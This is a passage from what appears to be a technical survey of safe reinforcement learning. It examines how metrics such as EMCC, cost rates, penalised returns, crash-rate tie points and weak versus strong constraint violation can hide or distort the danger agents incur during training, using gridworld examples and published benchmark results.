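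MCC(D) = the largest value of (longest streak / episode length) among the episodes in D,

and EMCC is the average of MCC(D) over all rollouts. The calculation takes five steps:

1. Choose a part of training to score. Eckel and colleagues score each third separately.
2. In each episode, find the longest streak and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. In each rollout, keep the largest of these fractions.
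4. Keep only the highest of the rollout values. In the published results, these are the top 10%.
5. Average the values that remain.

Step 4 is an application of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst given fraction of outcomes.

The longest streak in danger, as a fraction of episode length, can differ between episodes with the same cost rate. In a 20-step episode with six steps in danger, the cost rate is 0.3 however those steps are arranged. The fraction is 6/20 = 0.3 if the six steps are consecutive and 1/20 = 0.05 if they are six separate one-step visits.

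Eckel and colleagues compared five algorithms on continuous tasks, in which an agent moves freely instead of from cell to cell. Their own task, Circle2D, places the most rewarding point inside a circular danger region, so that the best safe policy approaches the point without entering. SafetyPointCircle1 comes from an existing benchmark. All values are averages over three seeds, few enough that small differences mean little. The following rows contain the clearest disagreements between EMCC and the cost rate:

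| Task and algorithm | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Cost per episode after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyPointCircle1 (limit 25): TRPO-Lag | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 74.73 |
| SafetyPointCircle1 (limit 25): SAC-Lag | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 182.4 |
| Circle2D, level 3 (limit 5): CPO | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D, level 3 (limit 5): WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
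| Circle2D, level 3 (limit 5): TRPO-Lag | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |

On SafetyPointCircle1, TRPO-Lag had half the cost rate of SAC-Lag but a higher EMCC throughout. On level 3 of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had equal cost rates, but in the last third of training WCSAC's worst streaks covered half an episode and CPO's only a fifth. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. But CPO's final policy was less safe, since it exceeded the cost limit while WCSAC's incurred almost no cost.

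TRPO-Lag's results on Circle2D show a weakness of EMCC. It had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last two thirds of training because it had stopped avoiding the danger region and took the shortest path through it. Episodes last at most 50 steps and the finished policy incurred a cost of 9, so a single crossing would give an EMCC of 9/50 = 0.18, close to the measured 0.19. Eckel and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A low, steady EMCC with a steady cost above the limit means the agent has settled on an unsafe policy.

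A second weakness is that EMCC depends on how many episodes each rollout contains, even when the agent's behavior is the same. In the four-episode run at the start of this section, the fractions are 3/20, 0, 1/12 and 0. If each episode is its own rollout and step 4 removes nothing, EMCC is the average of these fractions, about 0.06. If all four episodes form one rollout, EMCC is their maximum, 0.15.

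In the published comparison, TRPO-Lag and CPO collected 10 episodes per rollout, or 20 on SafetyPointCircle1, while the SAC variants and WCSAC collected one. If the episodes within a training phase are similar, keeping the top 10% of rollouts scores roughly the worst 1 in 10 episodes for an algorithm with one episode per rollout, but the worst 1 in 200 for one with 20. Part of TRPO-Lag's disadvantage against SAC-Lag may therefore come from how EMCC is calculated. CPO's advantage over WCSAC is more convincing, since CPO had the lower EMCC despite its larger rollouts.

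Dividing by episode length corrects one distortion but introduces another. In a task where a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward below a speed limit, episodes end early when the robot falls. In the first third of training, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had lower costs per episode than the algorithm SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO-Lag's EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB, and Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that SAC-LB explored more safely at that stage. Later the order reversed, and over all of training SAC-LB's cost rate was 0.73, against 0.17 for TRPO-Lag.

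On a small grid, dividing by episode length can give better behaviour a worse score. If the two danger cells of the 5×5 board do not touch, no streak can be longer than one step. A single entry then gives 1/8 = 0.125 in an episode that reaches the goal by the shortest route and 1/20 = 0.05 in one that never reaches it. EMCC is useful where an agent can stay in danger for several steps, but a plain count of entries is better on a board like this.

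### Training costs and rare bad episodes in recent work

By 2026, some researchers had made reducing danger during learning a goal in its own right. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) sets two aims for safe exploration. The main one is to minimize the total cost of all the policies an agent passes through during training, while still ending with a policy that earns a high reward. The other is to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce a very high-cost episode.

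Suppose two agents each train for 1,000 episodes and incur a total cost of 1,000. The first incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, while the second incurs 100 in each of ten episodes and nothing in the rest. The mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes is 1 for the first agent and 100 for the second.

SHAPO calculates the direction of each policy update from a nearby policy that performs worse than the current one. In a simplified case, Mani and colleagues show that this gives rare unsafe actions more weight in the update and rare safe actions less. They added SHAPO to several existing algorithms and tested each with five seeds. On two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, they measured the cost rate over 10 million steps, so a difference of 0.001 amounts to 10,000 units of cost. On two tasks where a simulated robot must run without falling, they counted all falls over 5 million steps. SHAPO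 improved safety, reward or both on all four tasks.

To measure rare bad episodes, they used percentiles of the cost per episode. The 95th percentile is the cost that 95% of episodes do not exceed. SHAPO lowered it for Ant, a four-legged robot. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it stayed near 1, so they reported the 80th percentile instead. A fall ends the episode in both tasks, so an episode's cost can only be 0 or 1, and a 95th percentile near 1 suggests that at least about one episode in twenty still ended in a fall. The 80th percentile only shows whether more or less than a fifth of episodes end in a fall, so it is a poor measure of rare falls.

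Percentiles can also miss the tail entirely. In the example with 1,000 episodes, the 95th percentile is 1 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one, because only 1% of the erratic agent's episodes incur a penalty. The erratic agent therefore looks safer by this measure. CVaR avoids the problem if the chosen fraction is small enough, because it averages the worst outcomes instead of using a single point.

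The benchmark *CRAX* measures how far an algorithm exceeds its permitted cost during training. If C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps and d is the limit, the cumulative violation is

the average of max(C(t) − d, 0) over training, divided by d.

A value of 0 means that the algorithm stayed within the limit throughout, and 0.5 means that its average excess was half the limit. The benchmark's limit is 25. If an algorithm's cost starts at 75, falls evenly to 25 over the first fifth of training and stays there, its average excess is 5 and its cumulative violation is 0.2. Doubling the training time with the cost still at 25 would halve the value to 0.1, although the harm would be the same, just as extra safe steps lower a cost rate.

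*CRAX* reports this measure for four algorithms on the easiest level of eight tasks, with ten seeds and 500 million steps each. P3O, which raises its penalty for costs whenever it breaks the limit, had the highest average score for learning quickly, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. But it had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot must run below a speed limit, its average excess over the cost limit was larger than the limit itself.

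On that task, three of the four algorithms exceeded the limit during training, but all four satisfied it at the end, so a table of final results would make all four look safe. On two other tasks, no algorithm ever exceeded the limit, but even an agent that ignored costs finished within it, so the lack of violations is not evidence of caution. On Point Push and Point Circle, all four algorithms noticeably exceeded the limit. *CRAX* attributes this to the agent having to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

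These numbers are calculated from curves of evaluations run at intervals during training. The calculation omits accidents that happen between evaluations, as well as those caused by exploratory moves if the evaluations exclude such moves. The formula also divides by the limit d, so it is undefined when the limit is zero. On the 5×5 board, where every danger entry is unwanted, the simulator can log each entry as it happens. Reporting the total and the rate per step is simpler and more complete.

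## What a comparison of cumulative reward hides

Papers often publish learning curves of return without a log of danger entries, so readers have to judge safety from the curves. On the 5×5 board, the return of an episode follows the formula given earlier,

R = G − 0.1 × n − D,

with G for reaching the goal (1 or 0), n for the steps and D for the danger entries. The formula assumes that the penalty comes on top of the step cost, which is the natural reading because Zhu and colleagues charge 0.1 for every step. If the penalty replaced the step cost, each entry would lower the return by 0.9 instead of 1.

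### Equal returns from unequal danger

| Episode | Reached the goal | Steps | Danger entries | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route through one danger cell | yes | 8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Long, safe route | yes | 18 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Short route through both danger cells | yes | 8 | 2 | −1.8 |
| Safe wandering until the step limit | no | 20 | 0 | −2.0 |

The short route through one danger cell earns the same cumulative reward as the safe route that takes ten steps longer. If the two danger cells are side by side, an agent can cross both in 8 steps and earn more than an agent that wanders for 20 steps without touching either.

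With these rewards, one danger entry reduces the return as much as ten steps do. Anyone who ranks agents by return on this board treats the two as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

The return also doesn't tell a reader how many times the agent entered a penalty region. An agent that earned −2.0 may have wandered for 20 steps without entering one, reached the goal on step 20 after one entry, or reached it on step 10 after two.

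With discounting, the amount of reward needed to offset an entry into a penalty region depends on when the entry happens. With γ = 0.9, an entry lowers the return by 1 on the first step, 0.48 on the eighth and 0.14 on the twentieth, even though the damage may be the same each time.

A comparison of cumulative reward can hide almost any amount of danger if the reward leaves out the penalty. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested several algorithms in a three-dimensional game world. In one task, the agent has to climb down into a cave quickly, and it loses health in long falls, which count as a penalty. PPO, an algorithm that ignored the penalty, collected a reward of 243 per episode and a penalty of 476. A variant that subtracted the penalty from the reward during training collected a reward of 238 and a penalty of 0.69. The rewards, measured before any subtraction, differ by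 only about 2%, so the two agents look nearly equal on reward alone.

### The penalty at which two agents tie

The ranking of two agents can depend on the size of the penalty even if neither agent changes its behaviour. Let c be the penalty for one entry, so that R = G − 0.1 × n − c × D. Agents A and B have equal returns when

c = [(G_A − G_B) − 0.1 × (n_A − n_B)] / (D_A − D_B).

Suppose agent A reaches the goal in 8 steps and enters the penalty region once, while agent B takes 14 steps and never enters it. Their cumulative rewards are equal if the penalty per entry, c, is 0.6. A scores higher if the penalty is 0.5 (−0.3 against −0.4), but B scores higher at the gridworld's actual penalty of 1 (−0.4 against −0.8).

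For the agent that crosses both danger cells and the one that wanders safely, the tie lies at

c = (1 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.1.

The reckless agent earns more cumulative reward at a penalty of 1 but would earn less at 1.2, so a small change to a penalty the experimenter chose would reverse the ranking.

The same formula works for whole training runs if G, n and D stand for totals. Suppose that in 30 episodes one algorithm reaches the goal 25 times, takes 400 steps and makes 20 danger entries, while another reaches it 15 times, takes 500 steps and makes 8 entries. With a penalty of 1, their total returns are −35 and −43, so the more dangerous algorithm looks better. With a penalty of 2, the totals are −55 and −51, and the ranking reverses. The two algorithms tie at a penalty of about 1.67. To check whether a ranking depends on the penalty in this way, readers need separate totals for goals, steps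 and entries, which a published return curve doesn't contain.

Tie points also show how much danger a reward function tolerates. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to published work on self-driving cars. It surveyed 19 papers and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. In the first comparison, seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination than to a car that stays parked.

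Then they looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

return when parked = p × (return of a successful drive) + (1 − p) × (return of a crash).

If parking earns 0, success 1 and a crash −9, the tie lies at p = 0.9, so the reward function favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate such a driver does. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the standards of real roads do not apply.)

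On the 5×5 board, too, an agent can enter danger repeatedly and still have a higher return than one that avoids it. An agent that never enters danger and never reaches the goal earns −2, while an agent that always arrives in 8 steps earns 0.2 minus its number of danger entries. The second agent has the higher return until it averages more than 2.2 entries per episode. If the first agent could stay in the start cell without penalty, it would earn 0, and the two would tie at 0.2 entries per episode, or one entry every five episodes. Most of the 2.2-entry margin therefore comes from the penalty of 0.1 per step, which has nothing to do with danger.

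### Training with a different penalty

These calculations change only the score and keep the agents' behaviour fixed. Agents trained with a different penalty also learn to behave differently, and the change in behaviour is sometimes abrupt.

Tomilin and colleagues varied how heavily the cost counted against the reward during training. These are their results for the cave:

| Weight on the cost | Reward per episode | Cost per episode |
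| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 610 | 408 |
| 0.5 | 442 | 399 |
| 1.0 | 197 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 203 | 1.2 |

The rewards at low weights are far higher than in the main results, so it is safest to compare them only with each other. The cost hardly changed between weights of 0.1 and 0.5, then almost vanished at 1.0. The tie-point calculation explains this drop. The agent trained at 0.5 earned 245 more reward than the one trained at 1.0 and incurred 397 more cost, so their two ways of descending are worth the same at a weight of 245/397, or about 0.62. At lower weights, leaping is worth more.

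A heavy weight can also stop the agent from doing its task. In another task, the agent had to collect health items and avoid poisonous ones. At a weight of 2.0, its cost was 0.03 and its reward was 0.00, so it stayed safe by collecting nothing.

The published environment most similar to the 5×5 board is the lava grid in *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023). The agent receives +1 at the goal and −0.1 per step, as on the 5×5 board, but stepping into the lava ends the episode. The lava grid also has a wall in the agent's way. With a probability of 0.25, a random action replaces the one the agent chose. The agents used Q-learning with 10% random moves, over 10,000 episodes and 70 runs.

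Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried rewards from −5 to 0 for entering the lava. Small penalties led to policies that often ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. Because they rescaled the results for plotting, the plots show the direction of the trade-off but not how many failures one would avoid by accepting slower learning.

The agent could also set the penalty itself, using the gap between the lowest and highest values it had estimated so far. When the agent never slipped, a fairly small penalty was enough to keep failures consistently low. As the probability of slipping into a random move rose to 0.5, the agent set larger penalties and took longer, safer routes. Failures still became more frequent, because the agent starts next to the lava and no penalty can prevent a slip.

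The theory behind this method gives a penalty large enough to make the best policy as safe as the environment allows:

(largest reward − smallest reward) × diameter / controllability.

The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from any cell and under any policy that eventually ends it. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up safe, and it shrinks as moves become more random. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that every penalty above the formula's value gives a safe policy. They also state that every smaller penalty gives an unsafe one, but this is not always true. Suppose moves on the 5×5 board never slipped and danger cells ended the episode. With a controllability of 1, the formula would give a minimum penalty of 8. But reaching the goal would earn more than zero from any safe cell, and ending in danger would earn less than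 zero, so the best policy would be safe with any penalty. The formula is better read as a cautious upper estimate of the penalty needed.

In another of their experiments, ranking the agents by return would have put the safest one last. A simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and hitting an obstacle ended the episode with a reward of −1. Three existing algorithms, two of them designed to respect safety limits, earned high returns but kept colliding. The agent that set its own penalty collided far less often but earned a lower return, partly because the task also rewarded every movement towards the goal.

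### Trading value against risk on a 6×6 grid

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) measured danger separately from the return and then combined the two. Their grid is 6×6. The eleven cells along the left and bottom edges are error states, which end the episode. There are two goals, one close to the error states, at the second cell from each of these edges, and one in the far corner. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Moves slip with probability 0.21.

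The *risk* of a cell is the probability that an agent starting there ends up in an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki had the agent maximise

ξ × value − risk,

where a larger weight ξ gives more importance to value. They wanted the risk to stay below 0.13 in every cell that was not itself an error state. The algorithm starts with ξ = 0, which minimises risk, and raises ξ until the risk in some cell crosses the limit.

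The lowest-risk policy had an average value of 0.442, and the highest-value policy had 0.46, about 4% more. Under the lowest-risk policy, the only unsafe cells were the 11 error states, which are unsafe by definition. Under the highest-value policy, 13 cells were unsafe, because the risk also exceeded the safety limit from two other starting cells. A ranking by return would favour the highest-value policy without showing this breach.

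The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that lay between these two and had no unsafe cells apart from the error states. If risk and reward use the same discount, maximising the weighted sum gives the same best policies as adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. The chosen weight corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56. The high-value policy corresponds to ξ = 4, or a penalty of roughly 0.25, so a penalty of that size would have seemed like a precaution without changing the policy.

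A suitable penalty did exist, but the algorithm found it by estimating the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki object to penalties because, although a large negative reward will usually keep the agent away from error states, the experimenter still does not know how large the remaining risk is.

They also found that the spread of returns doesn't measure risk. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible, since both produce consistent results. The shaded bands around the learning curves of CVI, SPI and CPP therefore don't measure danger either.

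### Penalty and temperature on a cliff grid

The right penalty also depends on settings of the algorithm that seem unrelated to safety. Many algorithms, including CVI, give the agent a bonus for entropy, weighted by a *temperature*. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies how temperature and penalty interact on a small version of the cliff grid.

Three cells in the middle of the bottom row form the cliff, and the right-hand column is the target. Every action elsewhere gives a reward of −1. An agent that falls in receives a penalty and stays there permanently, but it also stops losing reward for each step, so it has a reason to jump if the penalty is too small. Massiani and colleagues calculated the best policies directly, with γ = 0.95, so their results describe the policies that learning should arrive at and don't cover falls during learning.

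Raising the temperature had two opposite effects on safety. The most likely route moved away from the cliff, because cells beside it offer fewer safe actions to choose among. But the policy also spread its probability more evenly over the actions, which made the step over the edge more likely. A high enough temperature outweighed any fixed penalty.

A simple case shows why. In these policies, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/temperature), where Q is its estimated value, including future bonuses. Suppose that an agent has four directions, three of them equally good and the fourth worse only by the penalty c. To keep the probability of the fourth at 1%, the penalty must satisfy

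exp(−c/temperature) = 3 × 0.01/0.99,

which gives c ≈ 3.5 × temperature. A temperature of 0.2 requires a penalty of 0.7, and a temperature of 1 requires 3.5. The 5×5 board's penalty of 1 achieves 1% only up to a temperature of about 0.29. In CVI, the entropy weight τ acts as the temperature once the policy has stopped changing. Since τ is among the settings missing from the grid experiment, a reader cannot tell whether its penalty was a strong deterrent or a weak one.

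While the agent is learning, it chooses actions at random and every action keeps some probability, so no finite penalty brings the probability of a fall to zero. After training, engineers often deploy a version that always takes the most likely action, and a large enough finite penalty makes that version completely safe. A penalty that is sufficient for the deployed agent can therefore still allow falls during training.

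Training at a higher temperature can also make agents safer in a way that their return doesn't reflect. Massiani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum, rewarding them for leaning towards 40° and penalising them for falling past 90°. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed more upright and earned lower returns, so a comparison of returns without disturbances would have favoured the less robust agents. When the experimenters disturbed the agents' actions with noise of up to half the maximum control input, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided falling in 16% of episodes, while those trained at 0.5 avoided falling in all of them.

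### Final return, return per iteration and total return

"Return" can refer to several numbers from the same training run, and they miss different kinds of harm. Suppose that two agents each train for 30 episodes:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early episodes | 10 episodes of 20 steps, one entry in each, goal not reached | 15 episodes of 20 steps, no entries, goal not reached |
| Later episodes | 20 safe episodes of 8 steps | 15 safe episodes of 8 steps |
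| Final return | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total return | −26 | −27 |
| Danger entries | 10 | 0 |

The final return is the same for both agents because it covers only what they do at the end. It suits a buyer who receives an agent trained in a simulator and doesn't care what happened there, but it can't show how safely a robot learned on a factory floor.

The total return includes the early episodes, but A's total is still higher because its quicker success in later episodes outweighs its ten entries. A total of −26 over 30 episodes could also occur without any entries.

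The return per iteration is the most informative of the three here. A's curve is at −3 for its first ten episodes, and only danger entries can push a return below −2 on this board, so a reader can infer at least ten entries. This inference fails if the entries happen in short episodes. If A had reached the goal in 8 steps each time, with one entry on the way, its curve would have been at −0.8, the same as for an agent that took 18 safe steps. The curve preserves the order of events, so a reader can also measure sudden drops between iterations.

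### When the penalty is a true price

A defender of return can reply that these examples only show what happens when the penalty is wrong. If one danger entry does as much harm as ten steps of delay, the two episodes that earn −0.8 are equally good, and an agent that enters danger to save eleven steps has made the right choice. A bare count of entries would then be misleading, because an agent that avoided danger only by making no progress would score best.

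This reply draws support from the *reward hypothesis* of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which requirements goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the result, a reward function of the usual kind can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, plus a fifth. This excludes goals that a person cannot compare or cannot measure on a common scale.

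Continuity, one of the four axioms, matters particularly for danger. It requires that if a crash is worse than staying parked and staying parked is worse than arriving, some gamble between crashing and arriving is exactly as good as staying parked. Knox and colleagues' tie points rest on this axiom. People who accept a small risk of a dented bumper for a faster trip satisfy it. Someone who holds that no amount of output can justify any risk to a life violates it, and no finite penalty can represent that view. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant whose return is its yield. They consider it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake.

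Penalties can also fall short when there is a fixed limit on risk. If the plant's owner wants the highest yield with at most a 1% chance of an explosion, the best policy may have to choose at random between two actions in some state. Maximising a penalised return never requires such randomness, so even with a perfectly tuned penalty, an agent may not find the best policy within the limit.

For the penalty to weigh harm correctly against reward on a board like the 5×5 grid, some practical conditions would also have to hold. The goal, the steps and the entries would need values in the same unit. Each entry would have to do the same harm, so that breaking a tenth crate is as bad as breaking the first. If the experiment is meant to measure harm during learning, the return would also have to include every learning episode, including exploratory moves, without discounting late entries so heavily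 that they barely count.

Some real tasks can be scored almost entirely in money. Knox and colleagues note that monetary rewards are common where profit is the explicit goal, as in stock trading, and suggest using them for driving too. The US Department of Transportation even puts a price on the risk of death. It valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020 and uses that figure to weigh small reductions in risk against other costs, though a passenger's fear is harder to price.

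In practice, though, researchers often choose rewards because they make learning work. Knox and colleagues learned from the researchers how the rewards in eight of the driving papers were designed. In all eight, the researchers had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. One defence of low crash penalties is that a high one might teach an agent that still drives badly not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The agent would then train on one return and be scored on another, and a paper should report both.

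Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend the use of reward alone, but they choose their penalty to make the agent as safe as possible, whatever the task is worth, rather than to measure the harm of an accident. They acknowledge that it treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so a return calculated with such a penalty would overstate the harm of an accident that is easy to repair.

The experimenters penalized each step on the 5×5 board to hurry the agent along, and they do not argue in either version of their paper that a danger entry is as bad as ten steps. The rewards therefore do not seem to reflect how bad an entry is compared with a step. The returns of CVI, SPI and CPP show how well each algorithm did at the task as the experimenters set it, and a reader who thinks an entry is as bad as fifty steps may rank them differently.

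## Recording danger separately from reward

A return adds danger, delay and success into one number, so different episodes can have the same return. Researchers can avoid this by recording two signals after each action, a reward for progress and a cost for danger. On the 5×5 board, the reward would be +1 at the goal and −0.1 for each step, and the cost would be 1 for each danger entry. The experimenter then has to decide how much danger is acceptable instead of how many steps a danger entry is worth.

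### Constrained problems and budgets

A *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It lists the states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each outcome of each action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost and a budget d. The agent's task is to

maximise the expected return while keeping the expected cost per episode at or below d.

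"Expected" means the average over slips and the policy's random choices. With a budget of 0.1, an agent on the 5×5 board may enter danger once every ten episodes on average, and it should find the policy with the highest return within that limit.

An experimenter can set a penalty for danger and then find out how much danger the agent accepts, or set a budget for danger and then find out how much return the agent gives up to stay within it. The budget is easier to defend when people can say how much risk they would tolerate but not how large the penalty for an accident should be.

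Wendl and colleagues also favour the separation because it stops an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. This is true only of harm that the cost records. If a robot can also damage itself by hitting the edge of the board, a budget for danger entries does not limit those collisions.

Some budgets are impossible to meet. With a slip probability of 10%, a route with four steps beside a danger cell averages about 0.13 entries per episode, which exceeds a budget of 0.05. If every other route is worse, the problem has no solution. Theorists usually assume that some policy stays strictly below the budget. That assumption excludes a budget of zero, since the average number of entries can't be negative.

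### Single episodes can exceed the budget

A policy with a cost of 1 in every episode and a policy with a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others both satisfy a budget of 1 on average cost per episode. For a single episode, a budget of d guarantees only that the probability of a cost of k or more is at most d/k. With d = 1, up to half of the episodes may have a cost of 2 or more, and up to a tenth may have a cost of 10 or more.

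Vignola and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses, from the first episode on, has an expected cost within the budget. This is about as strong as guarantees on expected cost get. The agent starts with a rough model of its environment and at least one policy that is safe under every version of that model. It draws many sample models, each a guess at how the environment behaves, and uses a policy only if its predicted cost stays under a slightly reduced budget in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the truth, and the reduced budget covers the remaining error. As the agent gathers data, it narrows the samples down.

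"High probability" here means the chance, over the whole run, that the samples and the data give the agent a good enough picture of its environment. Even when they do, an unlucky episode can exceed the budget d, because the budget limits only the average. Vignola and colleagues leave per-state limits to future work.

In pendulum and cart-pole simulations with five seeds, their agent kept to the budget at every iteration, while an agent that checked only its average model did not. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle, using the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost. For such a car, one hard crash may matter more than a low average cost.

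Wendl and colleagues have the agent check its cost during the episode. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it switches to a known safe policy, and it switches when the sum reaches the budget d. The agent can therefore respond to bad luck early in an episode, but the forecast is an average, so the final cost can still exceed the budget. An experimenter who cares about single episodes should report the share of episodes whose cost exceeds d as well as the mean cost.

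### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

A learning agent changes its policy from episode to episode, so its expected cost changes too. Let C(k) be the expected cost of the policy in episode k. There are two common ways to add up the violations over K episodes:

weak violation = sum of (C(k) − d)

strong violation = sum of max(C(k) − d, 0)

Suppose that d = 1 and the costs alternate between 0 and 2. The terms of the weak sum then alternate between −1 and +1, so the weak violation is zero after any even number of episodes K. The strong sum ignores the negative terms, so the strong violation is K/2, or 15 after 30 episodes.

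In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) object that nobody would in practice consider an agent safe if it offsets violations in some episodes with excess caution in others. A car that crashes in one episode does not undo the damage by driving too carefully in the next. The cost rate has the same weakness, since an agent whose cost alternates between 0 and 2 has the same total as one whose cost is always 1. The cumulative violation in the *CRAX* benchmark avoids this weakness by setting negative terms to zero before averaging.

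Both sums use a policy's expected cost, which can differ from the cost logged for an episode. Suppose agent X alternates between a policy whose episodes always have a cost of 0 and one whose episodes always have a cost of 2. Agent Y keeps a single policy whose episodes have a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability. In both logs, about half the episodes have a cost of 2. But X has a strong violation of K/2, while Y has none because its policy's expected cost is exactly 1. On a small grid, an experimenter can calculate each policy's expected cost and tell the two agents apart. Applying the strong formula to logged costs instead gives about K/2 for both agents. That is a sensible measure of harm, but the theorems below do not cover it.

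### How a price for danger can oscillate

The alternating agent is a caricature of something that common algorithms really do. *Primal-dual* methods turn the budget into a price λ for each unit of cost. The agent improves its policy for reward − λ × cost, and after each episode the price changes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C(k) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below. It works like the penalty in an ordinary reward function, except that the algorithm keeps adjusting it.

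Take a task with only two routes. The reckless route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, the cautious route has neither, and the budget is 1. The routes tie at a price of 0.5. If the agent always takes the better route at the current price, and η is 0.2, learning goes like this:

| Episode | Price | Route | Cost | Weak violation so far | Strong violation so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
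| 1 | 0 | reckless | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | reckless | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | reckless | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | cautious | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | reckless | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | cautious | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The last two rows then repeat forever. The weak violation never exceeds 3, while the strong violation grows by 1 every two episodes. The best policy within the budget would take the reckless route half of the time, but no price makes the agent prefer that mixture. At 0.5 it is indifferent, and at any other price it wants one route only. (An agent that picks the best policy outright at each price is using a *dual* method. Primal-dual methods move the policy only part of the way each time, so their swings are smoother.)

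Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, damp the swings with *regularisation*. They give the agent an entropy bonus, weighted by τ as in CVI, and shrink the price slightly at every update. In the example, with τ = 0.2, the agent no longer jumps from one route to the other when the price crosses 0.5. The price settles at about 0.48 within a few episodes, and the agent takes the reckless route about 55% of the time. Its expected cost is then a steady 1.10, slightly over the budget. A smaller τ reduces the excess, but the step size has to shrink with it or the swings return, and smaller steps slow learning.

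### Testing the swings, and bounds on strong violation

Müller and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and one constraint. They made the reward conflict with the constraint because otherwise an agent can easily satisfy both and nothing oscillates. They compared the standard primal-dual and dual methods with regularised versions. For each method, they tried six settings and averaged the results of the best one over five runs.

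The standard primal-dual method kept exceeding its limit throughout the experiment, even though its average over all episodes kept improving. The regularised version's oscillations died down. The standard methods did better on the weak measure, while the regularised ones did better on the strong measure. Changing the learning rate affected how fast the standard methods oscillated, but not the size of the oscillations.

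Müller and colleagues conclude that the standard methods would keep violating the constraint indefinitely. They are extrapolating from a finite run, but this is reasonable because the swings showed no sign of shrinking. The experiment is evidence that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. The good results for regularisation come from tuned settings, since the settings in their theorem needed many episodes to show any benefit.

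On the 5×5 board, the safe route is as short as any other, so reward and safety do not conflict if the agent never slips. An agent that knows the board then has no reason to alternate between favoring reward and favoring safety. CVI, SPI and CPP also have no adjustable weight for trading one against the other, so the drops in their returns must have other causes.

Theorists compare methods by how fast the strong violation can grow with the number of episodes, K. If it grows more slowly than K, the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues limited the growth to about √K, but their method solves a linear program in every episode, which is slow on large problems. They left open whether faster primal-dual methods could also limit the strong violation.

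The 2023 dual method of Müller and colleagues also has a bound of about √K, but the agent must start with a policy that is certain to be safe, know by how much it is safe, and repeat it for a while before exploring. For a race car, they suggest a policy that stays well inside the track, even if it drives slowly. The 2024 primal-dual method needs no such starting policy, but its bound is about K^0.93. Later that year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) lowered the bound for an efficient primal-dual method to about √K.

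Their price does not drift up and down. It is zero when an optimistic estimate puts the policy within its budget, and otherwise it is

(episode length + 1) / ρ,

where ρ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the budget. With 20-step episodes and a margin of 1, the price is 21 per unit of cost. That is high enough that no policy can gain by breaking the limit.

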